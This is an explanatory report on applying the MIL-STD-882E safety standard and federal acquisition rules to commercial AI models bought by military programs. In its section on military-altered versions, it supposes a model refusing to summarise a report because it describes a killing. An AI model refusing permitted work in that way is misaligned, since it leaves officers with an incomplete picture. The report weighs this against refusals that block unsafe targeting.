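# Commercial Pretrained Models as Non-Developmental Items in Military System Safety

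## Purchased AI models in military systems and how their safety is judged

In system safety, engineers identify the ways a system could accidentally injure people or destroy property, reduce those dangers, and record who accepted the ones that remain. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E, System Safety* (2012) governs this work for American military equipment. It covers hardware and software, whether a program buys or builds them.

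Military programs now buy artificial intelligence models that commercial companies have trained, usually on data the buyer never sees and by a process the buyer cannot inspect. Under the standard, such a model is a non-developmental item, meaning something a program uses but did not develop. The program office (the government team that develops, buys and sustains a system) must still work out what the model could get wrong, and an official must still sign to accept the risk before soldiers are exposed to it.

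### The models

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train it, the developer runs an example through the network, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model is trained mostly to predict the next piece of a text. A vision model, which takes in images, might be trained to draw boxes around the people in a photograph. Nobody writes down a rule for what a person looks like. Any such rule is spread across the weights, and an engineer learns much less from reading them than from reading ordinary source code.

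A pretrained model is one that the vendor has already trained. It is usually called a foundation model if its training was broad enough for other people to build many different applications on it. A buyer can use a pretrained model as it comes or fine-tune it, which means training it further on the buyer's own data. For example, a few thousand labeled thermal images may be enough to adapt a detector trained on ordinary photographs. After fine-tuning, the buyer knows exactly what went into the small final stage of training but very little about the large stage before it.

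A buyer's control over a purchased model depends on who holds the weights. With an open-weight model, the buyer can download the weights, run the model on its own computers, fine-tune it, test it as often as it likes and keep the same version for years, though the vendor usually keeps the training data. With a hosted model, the vendor also controls the weights, and the buyer can only send inputs and read outputs. A model running inside a government network is still hosted if the vendor decides which version runs there.

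### How commercial models entered defense

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps instead of answering a single question. The Pentagon did not name the missions these workflows would support.

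In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gave its workforce access to Google's Gemini. It had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by mid-June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). The portal added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT on August 31, a step described as long-anticipated in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Staff may use the military edition of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). By late September the portal had drawn more than 2 million people in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Because this count is weekly and the June count is daily, the growth since June may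 be smaller than it looks. About half a million of the weekly users were "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

User counts are of little use to a safety engineer, since a chatbot that drafts memos is unlikely to kill anyone. The agreements of May 2026 matter more for safety because they brought commercial models onto classified networks, where operations happen. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a release from the War Department (a name the Defense Department now also uses), lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". Oracle joined a few hours after the other seven, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Anthropic was not listed, after a quarrel with the department over limits on how the military could use its models.

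In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill under which companies with AI deals of $100 million or more would report security incidents and worrying model behavior to the Pentagon (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The same month, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, published a report on AI projects that included weapons for target recognition. Officials acknowledged that such projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

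### Two running examples

Two invented systems will serve throughout.

Example A is an unmanned ground vehicle that hauls supplies along tracks where troops also walk. Its camera feeds a vision model that the program office downloaded as open weights and fine-tuned on its own images. The vehicle brakes when the model detects a person in its path, but keeps going if the model misses one. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes a similar real system, the Ground Based Operational Surveillance System, a mobile sensor platform whose software uses machine learning on live video to detect and track people and vehicles. That system is used only for surveillance, whereas the detector in Example A also controls braking.

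Example B is a hosted language model that works for a targeting staff, the officers who recommend what to strike. The model summarizes several hundred incoming reports and ranks them by apparent importance. It doesn't control any weapon, so it can cause harm only through what people do with its output. For example, it might leave out of a summary that families have moved into a building, or rank that report 140th when the officers have time to read only thirty. How much time such officers actually get is disputed. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace the humans who are supposed to authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

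### Hazards, mishaps and risk

MIL-STD-882E defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property, or the environment. In Example A, the hazard is a moving vehicle whose detector fails to register a person ahead, and the mishap is the collision.

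Under the standard's definition, a death is a mishap only if it was "unintentional". This excludes the deaths of enemy soldiers whom a strike was meant to kill, but includes those of a friendly patrol, or of a family in a house the staff mistook for a command post, even if the bomb worked perfectly and landed where the crew aimed it. The standard's definition of a hazard fits these mistaken strikes less well, because it refers to an "unplanned event" and the strikes were planned. The word "unintentional" also doesn't settle whether civilian deaths are a mishap when a commander expects some and goes ahead anyway. The department's separate accident-reporting rule, which the Air Force reproduces among its safety definitions, also covers unplanned injury to people outside the department when the department's activities cause it.

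Risk combines judgments of how severe a mishap would be and how likely it is. Severity has four categories, and a mishap belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria.

| Severity | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible, significant | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put three or more people in hospital | Reversible, significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
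| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one workday | Reversible, moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness without a lost workday | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Any mishap that could kill someone is rated Catastrophic, the highest severity category, whether it could kill one person or fifty. Both examples start in that category.

Probability has six levels. Frequent means likely to happen often in the life of an item, Probable several times, and Occasional sometime. Remote is unlikely but possible, and Improbable is so unlikely that one can assume it may never happen, which in numbers generally means less than one in a million. Eliminated is for hazards that no longer exist. The two judgments meet in the risk matrix:

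| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

The first column never falls below Medium unless the hazard is eliminated, and the standard does not allow training, warnings or protective gear to count as elimination. Even Improbable is hard to reach. Suppose the vehicle in Example A passes close to somebody 10,000 times in its service life. To keep the chance of a death over that whole life under one in a million, the chance on each pass must stay under one in ten billion. Testing alone could not show that. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the usual 95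 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so the program would need some 30 billion clean passes. It has to reach Improbable by other means, such as low speeds, separate sensors, or a route that keeps people and vehicles apart.

The calculation also depends on the period chosen. A probability is meaningless without a stated exposure, as the Department of the Air Force (2026) notes in safety rules for its Arnold test complex in Tennessee. Those rules put the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1, so an analyst there who relies on a person as a major safeguard may claim no probability level lower than Occasional. The rule covers one test center, which uses its own matrix. If the same limit were applied to Example B, where the safeguard is an officer reading a list, a wrongful death rated Occasional would be a High risk in the standard's matrix.

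### The eight steps

The matrix is part of an eight-element process in which later elements can lead back to earlier ones. The program manager and the contractor first document their approach, including how the right officials will accept risks. They then identify hazards by examining the hardware, software, users and operating environment, and record each hazard in a tracking system open to both government and contractor. Next, they assess each hazard using the matrix.

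The fourth element is finding mitigations, which have a fixed order of preference. The best option is a design choice that removes the hazard, such as routing the vehicle where no one walks. The next best is a design change that makes the mishap less likely or less severe, such as a lower top speed. Engineered devices, such as a bumper switch that cuts the motor, rank third, followed by warnings, such as a horn. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment rank last, and programs should avoid relying on them alone where someone could die.

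The team then implements the chosen measures and verifies by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection that they work. Once the measures are verified, an official must accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to the hazard. For Serious and High risks, a user representative of the same rank as the accepting official must formally concur. The eighth element continues for the life of the system. The program office watches for changes in hardware, software, missions and mishap data, and if a risk turns out to be worse than previously thought, it goes back to an official for acceptance.

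The standard acknowledges that the matrix is poorly suited to software. Estimating how often a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" and cannot be based on historical data. For software, the standard therefore combines severity with the degree of control the software has. This combination determines the level of rigor, which is the amount of analysis and testing required.

### Where the standard stands

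The 2012 text appeared that May, a few months before the image-recognition contest that set off the modern boom in neural networks. Its one amendment, Change 1, came out on September 27, 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the changes: a definition of civilian harm, a mention of civilian harm requirements among those a program should identify, and some wording edits. None of the listed changes concerns AI. The civilian harm text does matter for Example B, because it makes the document expressly cover civilian deaths and the destruction of civilian buildings, whereas programs had mostly read it with their own personnel and equipment in mind.

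A fuller revision of MIL-STD-882E has been under way for years. In 2021, the department chartered a joint working group to consider whether an industry standard could replace it. The group identified 31 candidates, found one worth examining closely, and rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and no rule that risks must be accepted before exposure. By October 2024, a technical team had found 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E, according to DeLuca and Vega (2024). If the department chose to keep and revise the standard, the Air Force would publish MIL-STD-882F in increments, with MIL-STD-882G to follow.

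An earlier draft of the F version, written by Air Force Materiel Command in January 2021, did cover AI. Green, who was giving a personal view and not the department's, quoted its cover letter. According to the letter, software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software, and MIL-STD-882E's guidance on machine learning was "woefully lacking". The draft added AI to the software safety process and defined some safety tasks for contractors. Its AI criticality index, which would have set how much analysis a model needs, was unfinished.

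No MIL-STD-882F appears to have been published as of December 2026. GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the amended 2012 text as active and most current, and the Arnold rules of May 2026 still cite it. The department has been working around the lack of a newer version. Slides from a 2024 National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) conference describe an online course on AI for system safety engineers, based on MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 and separate guidance for machine learning. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) summarizes department policy, which directs a program's lead systems engineer to apply the MIL-STD-882E method, so an engineer judging a fine-tuned vision model today still uses the 2012 tables.

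## What counts as a non-developmental item

The 2012 tables apply to a purchased model because it counts as software under the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E. The standard defines software as the instructions and associated data that let a computer do its work. This expressly includes commercial software, re-used software, software that the government gives to a contractor, and non-developmental items (NDI) in general. A neural network fits the definition because the program that runs it is the instructions and its weights are the data.

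### The safety definitions

An NDI is any hardware, software, network or other item that a program uses but did not develop "as part of the program". The standard gives five examples and leaves the list open:

- Commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) items are commercial items that need "no unique Government modifications or maintenance over the life-cycle of the product".
- Government off-the-shelf items are hardware or software that a government agency developed, produced or owns, and that also need no special modification.
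- Government-furnished equipment is property that the government already holds, or buys, and then passes to a contractor.
- Re-use items come from another program or from a separate application.
- Any other previously developed item counts if the program receives it "as is".

COTS is a narrower category than NDI, and COTS status is easier to lose because a product must meet the definition throughout its life. Suppose a vendor stops supporting a model after three years and the program pays a company to keep that version working for the government alone. The model is no longer COTS because it now needs unique maintenance, but it is still an NDI because the program didn't develop it.

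The same item can be an NDI for one program and not for another. Suppose the program in Example A fine-tunes its detector, and a second Army program later copies the finished weights into a different truck. For the second program, the detector is a re-use item and therefore an NDI, even though the two files are identical. The label indicates where the work was done, not how safe the result is.

Non-developmental status doesn't exempt an item from the standard's safety requirements. Once a contract invokes the standard, Section 4 sets the minimum safety effort for "any DoD system" and makes no exception for purchased items. Engineers must look for hazards in all of the system's software, purchased or not. The level of rigor depends on severity and control, not on who wrote the code. An item is safety-critical if analysis shows that it could contribute to a Catastrophic or Critical hazard.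 The detector in Example A would be safety-critical from the day the program downloaded it, even before anyone changed its weights.

AcqNotes, a reference site for defense program managers, gives similar general engineering advice. It uses the broader term "non-developmental software", which covers commercial, government-furnished, open-source and re-used code. It advises programs to evaluate such software early, write a test strategy for it and control which version is in use.

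The NDI label is useful mostly because engineers can use it to judge what records to expect. A program should hold the requirements, design notes and test results for anything it developed, but for an NDI it holds whatever the supplier chose or agreed to hand over.

### The procurement definitions

A contracting officer, the official who signs purchases for the government, works from other definitions. These are in *Part 2* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. They currently exist in two versions, the codified text and the *FAR Overhaul* text, which is part of a rewrite that President Trump ordered.

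| Term | MIL-STD-882E | FAR, codified text | FAR, overhaul text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-developmental item | Anything the program uses but did not develop | An existing item of supply that a government uses, exclusively for governmental purposes | An existing item of supply that a government already uses |
| COTS | A commercial item that needs no government-specific changes or upkeep | A commercial product that sells in substantial quantities and comes to the government unmodified | Essentially the same |
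| Commercial product | No definition | A type of product that people outside government customarily use, and that a seller has sold, licensed or offered to the public | Essentially the same |
| Minor modification | No definition | A change that leaves the "nongovernmental function" largely intact, with value and size as factors | A change that leaves the function largely intact |

According to *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, a June 2026 account by the law firm Schwabe, the council that writes the regulation first issued model deviations as interim replacements for each part. It then proposed permanent rules, including one for the definitions, with comments due around July 23. Until the council issues a final rule, a reference to "the FAR definition" is ambiguous unless it specifies the version.

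Under the FAR's codified wording, an AI model that the public also uses cannot be a nondevelopmental item (the FAR drops the first hyphen), because its use isn't exclusively governmental. A contracting officer would call it a commercial product, while a safety engineer would call it an NDI. The overhaul text drops the word "exclusively", so a commercial model could qualify once a single agency uses it. The underlying statute, which PolicyRisk's *Nondevelopmental Item* reproduces, is broader still and lists commercial products first among the things that count as nondevelopmental. Procurement law is commonly summarized as reserving the term for items governments use, which is accurate for the regulation but not for the statute.

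The procurement categories can also overlap. A license plate recognition model sold only to police forces would be a nondevelopmental item under either version of the regulation. If the company developed it entirely with private money and sold it competitively, in substantial quantities, to several state and local governments, it could also be a commercial product.

Contracting officers need these labels to decide which buying procedures apply, and by law they must prefer commercial products that meet the need. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*, in force since February 1, 2026, lets them treat supplies from a "nontraditional" contractor (roughly, a company that has not recently worked under the government's full cost-accounting rules) as commercial even if the supplies don't meet the definition. Under the same document,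 an item the government has bought using commercial procedures generally counts as commercial in later purchases, unless the head of the contracting office overrules this in writing. An engineer can therefore learn little from the word "commercial" in a contract file beyond how the government bought the model.

### An unmodified open-weight model

Suppose the program in Example A skips fine-tuning and installs the downloaded detector unchanged. This is the easiest case under the safety standard, because the program uses the weights but did not develop them, so they are an NDI. They are probably also COTS, though the standard doesn't define "commercial item", and it's debatable whether a free download from a research group is one.

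The FAR may not apply when an engineer downloads free model weights. It defines acquisition as acquiring supplies or services by contract with appropriated funds, and the download may involve neither a contract nor spending. If a company instead sells the program a supported copy of the model, that copy is likely to be a commercial product, because its maker licenses it to the public. To count as COTS, it must also be sold in substantial quantities, and the FAR's definition doesn't address a model that most people get for free.

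Even if the program leaves the model's weights unchanged, it develops much of what determines whether the vehicle stops. A detector usually attaches a confidence score to each possible person, and the program picks the score at which the vehicle brakes. If that score is too high, the vehicle drives on toward a half-hidden soldier whom the model detected with low confidence. The program also chooses the camera, the code that shrinks each image to the size the network accepts, and the logic between a detection and the brakes. It must analyze all of these as its own work.

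Engineers often round a large network's weights to fewer digits so that it can run on a small vehicle computer. MIL-STD-882E doesn't settle whether this counts as development. Rounding uses no new training data and may barely affect accuracy, but it changes nearly every weight. It makes sense to treat the rounded model as a new item until tests on the vehicle's own computer show that it behaves like the original.

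### A model that the program fine-tunes

Now suppose the program does fine-tune the detector on its own thermal images. The program did not develop the original weights, but fine-tuning them produces a new file. Did the program develop that file?

A commercial detector that a military program has trained further is arguably still a non-developmental item (NDI). The vendor designed the network and did most of the training, and the detector could already find people in photographs. But the program picked the images, ran the further training and decided when to stop, and the finished detector will make different mistakes from the original. MIL-STD-882E has no rule for an item that is partly inherited. Under its definition of commercial off-the-shelf (COTS), a model that needs a modification unique to the government isn't COTS, but it can still be an NDI.

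The case for calling the new weights developmental is stronger, because the definition depends on whether the work was part of the program, and the last round of training was. Calling them developmental is also safer. If that is a mistake, the program does some unnecessary analysis, whereas a program that wrongly treats the weights as the vendor's may rely on the vendor's test results to assess a detector the vendor has never run.

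Even if the weights are classed as developmental, the program doesn't know them as a developer would. It can account for its own images, its labeling instructions, its training code and settings, and the measured behavior of the finished detector. If nobody photographed soldiers in rain ponchos, the program is responsible for that gap and should be able to find it in its records. But if the vendor's photographs rarely showed people lying down, the tuned detector may miss a soldier asleep beside the track, and the program office will have no record of the reason. The most accurate entry in the hazard records would describe a developmental detector built on an NDI and list both as possible causes.

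A program can sometimes keep its own weights separate from the vendor's. Some fine-tuning methods freeze the original weights and train a small additional set, called an adapter, which can be stored in its own file. Others adjust every weight. Even with an adapter, each detection depends on both sets of weights, so an engineer usually can't trace a missed pedestrian to one file or the other.

Fine-tuning a model might not change anything the contracting officer sees. If the program tunes the model after the purchase, the government bought an unmodified product, and the purchase record will accurately show that. If the vendor tunes it before delivery, the model can still count as a commercial product under the Federal Acquisition Regulation if the modification is of a kind customarily available in the marketplace, or if it is minor. Companies routinely sell fine-tuning, so many changes would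 meet the first condition.

The test for a minor modification suits hardware better than neural networks. The codified text lets the contracting officer consider how much a modification costs compared with the final product. By that measure almost any fine-tuning looks minor, since a program might spend a few thousand dollars adjusting a model that cost millions to train. Yet inexpensive fine-tuning can greatly change what a model detects or refuses to do. The test also refers to "essential physical characteristics", which means little for a model because it is a file of numbers.

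The overhaul text removes cost as a factor and bases the test on whether the product's function has changed significantly. The accompanying guidance, quoted in SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update*, still refers to how the item works "outside of government use". The text and the guidance could lead to opposite conclusions about a detector that has learned to find soldiers in thermal images but still finds pedestrians in ordinary photographs. Its function as a whole has arguably changed, but its civilian function is intact.

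### A hosted model

The hosted model in Example B is best read as an NDI under the safety standard. The program did not develop the model and receives only its answers, but the model is still part of the targeting system because the Department of Defense defines a system to include the data and services it needs to do its job. However, the definition of NDI mentions hardware, software and networks but not services.

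The contracting officer would most naturally treat a hosted model as a commercial service. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Revision of Definition of Commercial Item* (2021) records the rule that split the old category of "commercial item" into commercial products and commercial services. MIL-STD-882E still uses the old term, so a hosted model can plausibly be COTS in the safety sense. It can't be COTS in the FAR's sense, which covers only an "item of supply", and for the same reason it can't be a nondevelopmental item under either version of the regulation. So even under the looser overhaul wording, the two officials reach different answers about a model bought as a service.

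The program's own contribution is easy to overlook because little of it looks like code. Hosted language models usually receive standing instructions, written in ordinary English, with every request. The staff's instructions might tell the model to put threats to friendly forces first, which could be why the report about families moving into a building ends up 140th. MIL-STD-882E includes "procedures" and "rules" in its definition of software, so there is a good argument that the instructions are software that the program developed. The same goes for the filter that selects which reports reach the model and the screen that shows thirty of them at a time.

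The definitions also do not account for changes to an item after delivery. If the vendor replaces the model the program received "as is" with another version, the program is using an item it has never assessed. Both versions are NDIs, so the label does not show that the model has changed.

### A model inside a contractor's product

Programs often get their models indirectly. Suppose the main contractor for Example A builds the vehicle and installs a detector licensed from an AI company. The contractor's work under the contract is part of the program, so the vehicle is developmental. The detector is still an NDI, because the AI company developed it for other purposes. If the contractor fine-tunes the detector for this vehicle, that training is part of the program, just as it would be if government engineers had done it.

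The labels would change if the facts were slightly different. If the contractor had already been selling the complete vehicle to mining companies and the Army bought one without changes, the whole vehicle, including the detector, would be an NDI. If the government bought the detector itself and gave it to the contractor to install, the detector would be government-furnished equipment, which is also an NDI. In both cases the program office would still have to find out how the detector could fail on a track where soldiers walk, which the mining companies had no reason to investigate.

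The FAR uses the term "commercial component" for a commercial product inside something larger, so an ordinary commercial detector can keep its commercial status in a vehicle that only the military would buy. Under the safety standard, the program manager and contractor must also pass applicable safety requirements down to subcontractors and vendors, although whether an AI company will accept them has to be settled in the contract.

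The definitions are hard to apply when a contractor develops an item partly for the program and partly for itself. For example, a contractor might improve its own detector throughout the project, sell the improved version to civilian customers, and install each release in the Army's vehicle. Some improvements might address failures in Army tests, and others complaints from a mining customer. "Developed as part of the program" has no clear meaning for such a detector. The program office can reasonably treat any change it requested or paid for as its own, but it will need the contractor's help to identify those changes.

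### A version altered for the military

Commercial language models refuse some requests, which military users may find inconvenient. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT declined a request for help prioritizing drone strikes. A targeting staff that bought that version could find that it refused the work in Example B.

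The article focuses on a contract document that the Pentagon released during a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The document lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and describes them as "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that they agreed to this. OpenAI called the document an early draft and said that the Pentagon had dropped the wording when the company objected. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said some days afterward that it was not the final version.

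The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but weak evidence that OpenAI built one. The agreement of February 27, 2026 kept the heading about refining Mission Models, though all the text beneath it is redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) also found that the July 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI envisaged "iterative refinement" of the companies' models for military problems. The government could give the companies test data for its own uses and brief them on missions and threats. Some military tailoring therefore seems likely, whatever happened to the clause on refusals.

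Some military versions of commercial models are unaltered. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI offered the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails, for the GenAI.mil portal, whereas Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models.

A version of the model with fewer refusals, made at the government's request, would not be COTS under MIL-STD-882E, because it would depend on a modification unique to the government. Whether it was an NDI would depend on who ordered the change. If the targeting program's own contract paid for the change, it was part of the program, and the program should analyze it as developmental work on top of an inherited model. If a central Pentagon office ordered the change under a separate agreement and then offered the result to the targeting staff, the altered model would be an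 NDI for that program, because the change was made outside it. No program would then have to treat the change as its own, even though the government had requested it.

Refusals can make a system safer or less safe. If a model declines to summarize a report because it describes a killing, the officers' list is incomplete, and fewer refusals would fix that. But a refusal might also stop the model from ranking people as targets on thin evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. The document doesn't specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind, so the phrase may mean something narrower. Either way, a program that asks for fewer refusals has written a safety requirement, and it must analyze that requirement as its own even if the vendor does all the training.

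The program would also need to know how the vendor made the change. A vendor can retrain the model to refuse less often, or switch off a separate filter that screens requests. Retraining may also shift the model's other behavior, so test results from the commercial version may no longer apply. Switching off the filter leaves the underlying model unchanged, but it will now answer requests that used to be blocked. MIL-STD-882E uses the same label for both, and a buyer who can only query the model may not be able to tell which change the vendor made.

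## What a program can require of a vendor by contract

When a vendor changes a model that the buyer can only query, the buyer depends on the vendor to explain the change. The vendor has to do so only if a contract requires it, and classifying the model as a non-developmental item does not create that requirement. A program can ask for a lot, including hazard analyses and test data, but commercial buying rules start from the vendor's usual terms, so the program has to write most of its safety demands into the contract.

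### The preference for commercial products

By law, agencies must prefer commercial products that meet their needs. Department of War rules in force since February 2026 also require departments to look for chances to use commercial and "other non-developmental software" at every stage of an acquisition. This requirement comes from the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2009.

Two executive orders of April 2025 strengthened the commercial preference. Executive Order 14265, on defense acquisition, called for a reform plan that puts commercial solutions first and directed the secretary to eliminate or revise unnecessary defense additions to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Executive Order 14275 set the policy that the FAR should contain only provisions that are required by statute or "essential to sound procurement". The commercial preference meets that test because it is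 statutory, but many of the other rules that officials once had to weigh alongside it do not. The department's 2026 rules cite both orders as their basis.

Defense buyers already use the rewritten FAR Part 12, which governs commercial purchases. It replaced the codified text for them on February 1, 2026, and stays in effect until the department rescinds it or the permanent regulation incorporates it. Under the rewrite, buyers can use simplified procedures for purchases up to $9 million, or $15 million for emergencies and cyber defense, according to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation*. These purchases need no formal evaluation plan. A license for the detector in Example A could easily cost less than $9 million, so the purchase might go through before anyone asks a safety engineer what the vendor should deliver.

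The permanent version is still a set of proposals. On June 23, 2026, the council that writes the FAR proposed new text for 20 parts. One proposed rule, FAR Case 2026-002 (FAR Council, 2026), covers acquisition planning and market research. According to PolicyRisk's *Revolutionary Overhaul Part Deux Hits Federal Buying* (2026), it would require agencies to buy commercial products and services "to the maximum extent practicable". Comments closed on July 23, and the council gave no date for final rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). Part 12 came in a second batch on September 18, with another 30 days for comment, and Wiley expected a last batch before the end of the year (*FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, 2026). The final text may differ from the interim rules that contracting officers use today, since some of the June proposals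 go further than those rules (Pillsbury, *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, 2026).

The preference for commercial products does not force a program to accept a model without evidence, because it applies to products that meet the need, and the program describes the need. If the Army asks for "a detector that finds pedestrians", dozens of products qualify. If it asks for a detector whose supplier will report how often it misses people lying down, few may qualify. The contracting officer will then reasonably ask why the program ruled out products that satisfy other buyers. The program can best justify the requirement by citing a recorded hazard in which the vehicle could run over a sleeping soldier.

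### Licenses and technical data

The government usually takes commercial software under the vendor's standard license. The codified defense supplement to the FAR makes this the default unless the license conflicts with federal procurement law or fails to meet the users' needs. The government wanted to attract companies with millions of civilian customers, which have little reason to rewrite their terms for one more. A program that needs rights beyond the standard license has to negotiate for them and usually pay.

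Under the same codified policy, the government cannot require a vendor to hand over technical information that the vendor does not customarily give the public, except information that documents changes made to the software at government expense. A program that pays a vendor to fine-tune a detector can therefore require a record of that fine-tuning, including the images used and the settings chosen, but it can't require the same for the original training.

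The February 2026 rules for Part 12 still refer buyers to section 227.7202 of the supplement for the policy on commercial software. For technical data on commercial products, they refer buyers to section 227.7102, which the companion rules for Part 27 mark as reserved (empty). A program should ask its lawyers which text governs before relying on either.

Those companion rules, the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, also define terms for non-commercial purchases. "Computer software" includes source code, design details, algorithms and anything else that would let someone recreate the program, but not databases or manuals. "Technical data" means recorded scientific or technical information, including manuals but not the software itself.

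A neural network fits these categories awkwardly. The vendor's training code is plainly software. The training images look like a database, so they are not software, and whether they count as technical data is arguable. The weights could be called material needed to recreate the program, though they are neither instructions in the ordinary sense nor a manual. Test results are the easiest to classify, because they are recorded technical information. A contract that asks only for "the software and its documentation" might therefore get the program a working detector and a user's guide but no test results.

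A narrower category, "form, fit, and function data", describes an item's overall performance well enough for a buyer to identify a substitute. For a detector, this could mean the image size it accepts, its speed and its detection rate on a stated test. Under the codified supplement, the government can ask for such data even with a commercial product. The data would help the Army compare two detectors, but a detector with a good overall detection rate can still have a serious weakness at night or in rain.

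A program can require more of a vendor if it pays for development. The Part 27 rules require contracting officers to specify the data the contractor must deliver, the schedule, and how the government will decide whether the data is acceptable. Where practicable, each item has its own line and price. Specifying a test report this way makes its delivery enforceable, but the separate price also shows anyone looking for savings how much deleting the report would save.

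The government's rights depend largely on who paid, which under the rules is decided "at the lowest practicable level". If a contractor trains an adapter for Example A entirely at Army expense and leaves the vendor's weights frozen, the Army has a good claim to broad rights in the adapter, whatever license covers the rest of the model. If the contractor instead adjusts every weight, privately and publicly funded work is mixed throughout one file, and the rights are much harder to settle.

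The department is poorly placed to insist on vendors' training records while it is trying to persuade reluctant companies to sell to it. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) calls the department's strategies for acquiring intellectual property in AI "conflicted". Successive administrations tried to draw Silicon Valley companies into defense work, with mixed results. Google's work on Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in imagery, caused friction between the company's staff and its management.

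A program that downloads an open-weight model may have nobody to negotiate with. The publisher offers the model under a public license and owes the Army nothing beyond that license. The program can pay a company for support and assign it duties by contract, but a company that did not train the model may know little more about the training than the Army does.

### Other transaction agreements

The July 2025 awards to the large AI companies took a different legal form. Anthropic described its award as a "two-year prototype other transaction agreement" with a $200 million ceiling. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* (2025) explains that such agreements are binding and fund research and prototypes, but are not subject to all the regulations that govern ordinary contracts.

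The usual data rights clauses don't apply automatically to an other transaction, so the government and the vendor negotiate those rights. The government can ask for access to the vendor's internal test results, or for permission to share them with an outside evaluator, without first arguing for an exception to the commercial license policy. But it also starts without the clauses that would protect it in an ordinary contract, so if its negotiators forget to ask for test data, no standard clause gives the government a right to it.

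The change matters less for MIL-STD-882E, because the standard has always bound a vendor only when an agreement invokes it. An other transaction agreement can invoke it in the same words as any other contract.

A vendor is more likely to accept these requests before the prototype agreement is signed. The statute on prototype agreements lets the department award follow-on production to the same company without a new competition if it awarded the original agreement competitively and the prototype succeeds. The government then has no rival bid, so adding a right to receive test data will probably cost more, if the vendor agrees at all.

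The $200 million figures also overstate how much money was committed. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI, and HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999, with an end date extended to June 2027. That is about 1 percent of the $200 million ceiling, which better reflects what both sides hoped for than what either could threaten to withhold.

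### Safety tasks under MIL-STD-882E

The safety standard supplies contract language that a program can use. Much of it consists of numbered tasks that describe work for the contractor, such as Task 301, a safety assessment report, and Task 401, safety verification. The Department of Defense writes that each desired task "shall be specifically called out in a contract". If a contract cites the standard without naming a task, only the definitions and the general requirements in Section 4 bind the contractor. The program should list each task it wants by number in both the request for proposals and the statement of work, and fill in the details that the standard marks as required.

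These tasks are unlikely to be in the contract unless the program adds them. The February 2026 rules require commercial solicitations to include provisions on matters such as cybersecurity assessments, Buy American certificates and business with the Maduro regime in Venezuela, but none of the required provisions concerns system safety.

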